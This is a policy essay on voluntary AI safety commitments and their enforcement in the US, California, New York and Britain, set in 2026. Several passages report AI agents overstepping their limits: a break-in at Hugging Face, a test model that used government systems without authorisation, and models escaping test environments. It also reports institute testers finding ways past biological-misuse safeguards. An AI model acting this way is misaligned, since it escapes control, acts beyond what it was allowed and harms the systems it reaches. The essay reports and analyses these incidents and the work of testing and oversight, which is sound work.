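| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed type of risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
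| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper's two figures for weight security differ only because the text lists Palantir at zero and the table of scores lists it at 100%. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The average score for watermarking was 92%, but this includes full marks for Anthropic, which did not make an image generator. Among the eight companies that did make audio or visual models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The score means that the companies had a marking system and worked with others on standards. It does not measure how well the marks survive once a picture is circulating, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

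The 35% score for red-teaming may be too harsh. Seven companies documented internal red-teaming, eight documented external red-teaming, and two showed that they had covered the full list of risks, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. The others may have tested without publishing anything, which would have violated only the commitment on public reporting. A company that published a long report on its red-teaming but fixed none of the flaws would earn the points, while a company that fixed the flaws it found but published nothing would get none, even though its users would be safer.

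The scorecard counts public evidence that a measure exists. It has no data on harm and cannot show that the pledges caused the measures. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to do that.

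Events in 2026 showed that a high score guarantees little. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with full marks for red-teaming. OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had used government and other systems without authorisation, and the State Department said the model had sent it 20 visa applications through a public form. A regulator who had relied on the scorecard to decide where to look for trouble would have focused on other companies. These incidents don't show that the testing was useless, because a company that watches its models closely will discover and report more misbehaviour than one that doesn't, and no one knows what would have happened with less testing.

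Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be specific, fit each company's role and allow the public to check them. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so people campaigning for a law could not tell whether the pledges were a good reason to stop.

### Federal testers get access to the models

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing with the government by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department, test their models directly. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

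In May 2026 the center announced further agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. A company that signs gives the testers access but still decides when to release its models.

The immediate reason for the new interest in testing was the risk of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave only selected organisations access. A hospital could use such a model to find and patch flaws in its network, but a criminal could also use it to find them first. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers may submit their most capable models for classified testing for up to 30 days before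 releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft out of concern for innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the testing period was shortened.

The order put the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury in charge of setting up the tests and gave the Commerce Department only an advisory role. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Brennan Center doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to make up for the loss. The order also left open what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about how serious a flaw was.

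### Whether a test has ever changed a release

Officials have changed how companies release models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to tell Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version it had just opened to the public. The public lost access to the models. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the administration's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, so its request delayed the launch by at least 12 days.

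It is much less clear that a test result caused either decision. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic apparently because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified testing could not have started by then. OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Officials may well have run tests during that preview, but OpenAI did not mention a result in its explanation, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited launch simply to pressure from the administration.

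Testing has had a more modest documented effect. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing should lead to repairs like these, since both sides want the flaws fixed. A harder case would arise if a test revealed a danger that the developer couldn't fix quickly and the company would lose money by waiting. No such case is publicly known, and it is unclear whether federal testers have encountered one privately.

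The secrecy is partly justified, because a published account of how a model breaks into networks would help people who want to do the same. But officials could publish the date of a test, the general type of danger and whether the developer changed anything, without revealing the method.

### Licensing in all but name

On 4 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers the hacking ability of advanced models and that companies take part by invitation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House that day. The government did not publish the text, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy. This is understandable, because it is hard to prepare for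 a test without seeing the rules. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and argues the point more fully in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues there that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government made an example of Anthropic, OpenAI then did as officials asked, and the administration gave permission for the general release. After that, any developer would think hard before declining a "voluntary" test. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, had reached the same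 conclusion about the June order before the government acted against Anthropic, although it favored the 30-day window over the original 90.

The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. That doesn't refute Conner's claim, which is about what officials do. A better test is whether the parts of a real licensing system are present: a rule on who needs a licence, a standard to meet, an official decision, and a penalty for going ahead without a licence. The release of GPT-5.6 included a decision, and Anthropic's experience can plausibly be read as the threat of a penalty. The unpublished framework may contain the rule and the standard, but outsiders can't check.

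"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to OpenAI in June and July 2026. The evidence that it describes a lasting system is limited to two cases within a month, both from before the framework was finished. One of them involved an export power that the government could have used without a testing programme. Conner's organisation also consistently criticises the administration, though the article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

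If Conner is right, the voluntary label leaves companies worse off in one respect, because an informal request has none of the protections of a licensing law. Such a law, if passed by Congress, would normally set out its criteria, and a company denied a license could go to court. If courts treated models or their output as protected speech, the law would also have to require prompt decisions and make the government justify a refusal. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

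### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump published a second set of pledges after a meeting with company leaders at the White House. The document is known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the July 2023 pledges, did not sign.

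The agreement has four points, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies will run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They will give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators will assess each company, and an independent committee of its board will review reports on progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

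In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the Joint Commitment as a move toward a standard of self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, though he says other questions remain unanswered. The commitment improves on the 2023 pledges, which provided for no auditors or board committee. It also addresses the harm from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had just occurred. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. An independent committee with access to such warnings might have acted on them.

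Much depends on details that are still missing. If the auditors check only that a company has the controls it promised, their certificates may mean as little as those of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The board committee gets its reports from inside the company, and the administration has not said how it will monitor these measures. In 2028, it may be no easier for an outsider to tell whether the companies kept these promises than it was for Wang and colleagues with the first set.

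The readings from Cato and Lawfare conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different documents. Londoño discusses companies' general safety practices, where the government has asked for promises and left the companies to carry them out. Conner discusses tests of hacking ability, where officials have already delayed one model and forced another off the market. The same developer can face heavy official pressure over a model's ability to attack a bank and almost none over how it supervises its own experiments.

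In October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House announced that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Officials described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but their statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Companies may comply because they fear a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June, which again makes the government's discretion more important than the written rule.

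### Who the federal testers answer to

A testing body can be a check on companies only if it can report bad news, and the Commerce Department's center has become less able to do so publicly. The Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026) that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its AI safety reports no longer appeared. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its counterpart. It has had no permanent leader since the summer or early autumn. One director lasted four days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is filling in.

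Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior center officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months before.

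Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that testers with access to the president will get more money and attention. Both could happen, though there is no public evidence so far that anyone has altered a result. Ministers' departments run many respectable laboratories, and publishing results usually protects them from political interference. In the AP's comparison, federal car-safety researchers crash cars into walls and share the data, so an official who wanted to hide a bad result would have to explain a gap in the record. The center's reports are no longer appearing, so a hidden result would not leave a noticeable gap.

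The change also affects companies with good results. OpenAI has called for more money and support for the center, and companies benefit from a favourable report by a body that the public trusts. They benefit less if that body answers privately to politicians, especially if they have quarrelled with those politicians, as Anthropic has.

### Whether the pledges held off a law

There is little sign that the 2023 pledges displaced binding restrictions. Congress was not about to impose a pause or a licensing requirement, and the administration that collected the pledges went on to make some testing reports compulsory. A later president reversed that for reasons unrelated to the pledges. The pledges may have made the problem feel less urgent to legislators, but nobody has shown that a particular bill failed because of them.

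In 2026 there were more proposed restrictions for voluntary measures to displace. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists other senators' proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a joint bill. None of these proposals had a date for a vote.

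Early on the day of the Joint Commitment, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had already stalled. The order of events was the same with President Clinton's energy tax. Trump opposed federal legislation anyway. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, blamed the speed of the technology and the lack of consensus, and said they had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Neither explanation depends on the companies' promises. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep trying.

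Still, the Joint Commitment gave opponents of a law something to cite. Trump praised self-policing and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the government's own testers had by then been doing so for two years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If it does, the agreement will have been a first draft of regulation, as Wildeford hoped such promises would be. The 2023 red-teaming pledge also led to regulation, but a new president revoked the order.

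OpenAI has used the voluntary record to argue for a federal law. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which the company published the day after Trump's June order, counts the White House commitments and the companies' work with the center among the existing building blocks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would have Congress strengthen the center, turn recent and pending state rules such as California's SB 53 into national law, and then prevent the states from making their own. Such a law would make some voluntary practices compulsory, but it would also shut out the state legislatures, which had acted while Congress had not.

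## California's frontier AI bills: from release limits to disclosure

While the White House relied on pledges, California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 to forbid the release of dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047 by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, on 29 September. It still got further than the pause and the licensing agency discussed in Washington in 2023, which never came near a vote. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish how they manage the gravest risks but doesn't limit what they may release.

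### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modified versions of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

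The main restriction barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would first judge the risk itself, without needing official approval for a release. The attorney general could then sue or ask a court to stop the company.

Most of the other duties were safeguards. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol that described its tests, and be able to shut the model down. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test for critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

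The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the state could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one.

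### The argument from a "nascent" science

Anthropic (2024) argued in the most detail that the science was too young for such a law, in a July 2024 letter offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. The version then before the Assembly let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong, and it set up a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. Anthropic objected that AI safety was "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Its own testing policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It argued that state officials had never built such a model and might be wrong about which precautions worked.

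Anthropic proposed that companies publish protocols but decide their contents themselves. The state would punish companies that lied about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, went further in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance nobody had written yet.

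The bill's supporters replied that it required developers to "consider" official guidance, but not to follow it. They also noted that large companies had already promised to run safety tests. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener said the bill asked these companies "to do what they've already committed to doing". Supporters also argued that if legislators waited until the standards were completely settled, they might never act.

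Lofgren's point also applies to voluntary testing. If evaluations can't reliably show that a model is dangerous, they can't reliably show that it is safe either, yet companies use them to decide on releases. The immaturity of tests is a good reason not to let an agency prescribe one particular test, but a weaker reason to reject a duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply in other fields where good practice keeps changing.

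In August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee moved the bill in that direction by removing the Frontier Model Division, giving some of its tasks to an existing agency, and narrowing the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The final bill required "reasonable care" rather than the earlier version's "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It kept the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, although Anthropic had opposed both.

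Anthropic (2024) then changed its position, telling Newsom in a second letter, in August, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It repeated that the science was too new for very prescriptive laws, but added that this was also a reason to push companies to develop the science. Yew and Judge cite this passage as an example of using the science's newness to argue against binding rules. That description fits the July letter better than the August one, where the passage appears in a list of the bill's benefits.

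In the August letter, Anthropic also suggested that detailed rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

### Federal competence, open models and the economy

In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks should be left to federal agencies with the right expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. It did not argue there that evaluations were "nascent", a remark Yew and Judge quote from OpenAI's 2023 reply to a request for comment. OpenAI did support a state bill on watermarking in the same session.

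Voluntary commitments were a secondary part of OpenAI's case. In its letter, the company cited the 2023 White House pledges as one sign that Washington was already dealing with the problem. It also said the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the first signatories had promised roughly what they were already doing.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He said that ideally Congress would act, but it had not and probably would not. He also said the threat to leave made little sense, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Anthropic agreed that federal action might be best in theory but also doubted that Congress would act in time.

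The objection about open models, whose weights anyone can download, was stronger. SB 1047 required developers to consider what a model could do after other people had modified it, including by removing its safeguards. A company that publishes the weights can't prevent such changes. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models and that small companies would lose access to technology they couldn't afford to build. According to Yew and Judge, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill. Lofgren's warning that developers could use "kill switches" to shut down other people's products was less convincing, since a company that offers a model through its own servers can already withdraw it.

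The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it. In a 19 August letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they said the amendments had left substantial problems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did the three advocacy groups that sponsored it.

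### Why Newsom vetoed it

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. And it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

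In his message, Newsom rejected the idea that only Washington should act, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He came closest to offering an alternative when he noted that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance and that state agencies were studying threats to infrastructure. He did not mention the companies' voluntary tests or discuss open models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, a year later, helps show which objections mattered most. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't depend on where a model is deployed, so neither feature was enough to stop him from signing it. It is also a state law, so the objection that regulation belongs to the federal government can't have been decisive. Of the objections, the demand for evidence before strict rules best explains the difference between the two bills. It is related to the "nascent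 science" argument but broader.

Voluntary testing seems to have had little direct influence on the veto, because opponents used it as a secondary argument and Newsom did not repeat it. Private conversations may have mattered more than the letters, and the members of Congress who asked for a veto were influential in Newsom's own party. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, who blamed the power of a wealthy industry. In it, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", and complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms in time to amend the bill.

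### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to propose a way forward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify". Companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies could check their claims. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow this approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

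Most of the content of SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, came from voluntary practices that had done little to defeat the earlier bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) emphasise transparency, whistleblowers and incident reports as ways to learn about the risks.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
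|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Safety protocol | Required, and judged by a standard of reasonable care | Required, with content up to the company, which must follow it |
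| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Mainly employees who work on critical risks |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
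| Dedicated state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 dropped the release ban and the main means of verification, but kept the written protocol, incident reports and a weaker form of whistleblower protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) later found that late amendments meant the whistleblower rules protect fewer people.

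If a developer's tests gave ambiguous evidence that a new model might help an amateur attack a power grid, SB 1047 would have required the developer to decide whether the risk was unreasonable and, if so, to withhold the model. Under SB 53, whether the developer can lawfully release the model depends on its own framework. Release would break the law if the developer had promised to delay any such model, but would probably be lawful if it had promised only to weigh the risks against the benefits. Precise promises therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones.

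Anthropic warned in an August 2024 letter that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It wanted liability for catastrophes as a stronger incentive. SB 53 creates no such liability, but Anthropic endorsed it and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description of SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the August letter, which said that the bill let companies decide the details of their protocols.

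SB 53 matches many of the changes Anthropic sought in July 2024. Companies write their own protocols and have 15 days to report an incident, and cloud companies do not have to identify their customers. The law creates no new regulator and protects fewer whistleblowers. It omits shared liability, which Anthropic had proposed as the core of its alternative. Anthropic may well have influenced the law, but other firms also wanted a lighter bill, and the expert group had independently recommended disclosure.

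### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. Several had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the main gain is that a company now risks a penalty if it quietly abandons its framework or lies about it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a long study published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" whose purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. They argue that legislators who act early may entrench methods that don't work, but that acting late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is a better answer to the nascent-science argument than waiting, because it makes companies supply some of the missing evidence.

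Yet the study describes basic choices that California still has to make, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It also recommends stronger capacity for outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Three of the writers, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write the 2025 report that inspired the law, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. They have some reason to favor the approach, which makes their list of gaps more persuasive.

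The study's summary doesn't give the number of incident reports or mention any penalty against a company. The public can't count the reports because they are confidential. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish only a yearly summary without names. The first is due in 2027. Developers also send the office regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

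Outsiders can read a company's framework but have little means of checking whether its staff follow it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips or a suspicion that something is wrong. There is also no official standard for a good framework. A California State Assembly analysis noted that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law does not require continuous checks on whether a model remains reliable.

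Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to be below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the act, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer, count only if there are signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

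The break-in might have counted as an incident under SB 1047. The bill's definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a model's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a site for sharing models did not raise that risk. The release ban would have helped less, because it did not apply to models a company was only training or testing. The governor's office says dozens of recent incidents involved models that escaped from test environments. In those cases, the useful parts of SB 1047 would have been its security, shutdown and reporting rules.

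### California reconsiders

Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop stronger proposals, which they published two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. The state should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

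SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, would have required audits and a working shutdown procedure. The new proposals go further in some respects, since the state would have needed a court order to stop a model under SB 1047. Newsom also criticised Washington for leaving regulation to the companies, although SB 53 leaves companies to write their own frameworks.

So far these are only recommendations. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no current law requires a frontier model to meet a safety standard before release. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, creates officially recognised auditors but does not require companies to use them. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, without requiring developers to hire one. New bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date, and Newsom leaves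 office in January 2027.

If California adopts the proposals, the veto will have delayed rules on audits and shutdown by more than two years. Some delay may have been worthwhile, because legislators now know much more about how models misbehave. But much of that knowledge came from the break-ins, and SB 53 did not require a report of the best-known one.

### New York and the federal challenge

New York followed a similar course. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which removed the ban. The rewritten law keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American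 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Even these lighter laws face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses reports that California's are among its targets. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

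Congress could override the states directly, but by early December 2026 it had not, and Senate talks on a bill that would do so had stalled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the states as laboratories whose different approaches could inform a national law. A national law that copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further would stop that experiment just as California is considering mandatory audits and shutdown powers.

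## Testing pledges in Britain and binding duties in the European Union

Britain and the European Union have regulated largely the same AI developers in different ways. In November 2023, Britain persuaded the leading companies to let governments test their models before release, and set up an institute to do the testing. It still relies on that agreement. Also in November 2023, EU governments and the European Parliament were arguing over whether to rely on self-regulation for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, but they decided on legal duties and fines.

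### The Bletchley agreement and the institute

At an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and others had agreed that governments should help test their next models for dangers to national security and the public. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, was to run the tests. The agreement created no legal duty and set no deadline for handing over a model.

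According to Computer Weekly, the House of Commons science committee said in May 2024 that it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models. The committee asked which models the institute had tested and whether developers had changed anything as a result. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name companies that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. By the end of the year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

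The institute has since found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the company had changed its software and retrained its filters in response.

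The institute has also published some measurements of how well safeguards work. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The developer's own work may explain most of this improvement. The institute still defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested.

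No company is publicly known to have cancelled or long delayed a release because of the institute's findings. The institute has no power to require either, and it does not certify models as safe. Like the federal tests in the United States, the institute's tests have worked best on flaws that developers were willing and able to fix.

Testing carries its own risks. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had recently taken consequential actions that nobody intended. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls. Narayan said existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents.

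### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

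The administration reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. During that time, companies could release a model to the British public while the British government's testers waited for access. Both companies could legally withhold their models because the institute has no legal right to see them.

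Members of Parliament have also found the institute hard to reach. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request made almost two months earlier had not been confirmed until that week.

### The postponed bill

Sunak presented government testing as an alternative to early legislation. In a speech the week before the Bletchley summit, he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and said the government was instead building its own capacity to evaluate models.

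In February 2024 Sunak's government said it would legislate if existing measures were no longer adequate and if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Under those conditions, the science committee's complaint three months later about access was an argument for legislation. Sunak lost the general election that July.

The Labour Party won on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Its large majority meant it could have passed such a law easily, so the threat of legislation was much stronger than the one behind the White House pledges. According to early reports, the planned bill would make the companies' existing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence.

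The government never introduced the bill. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year and that the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

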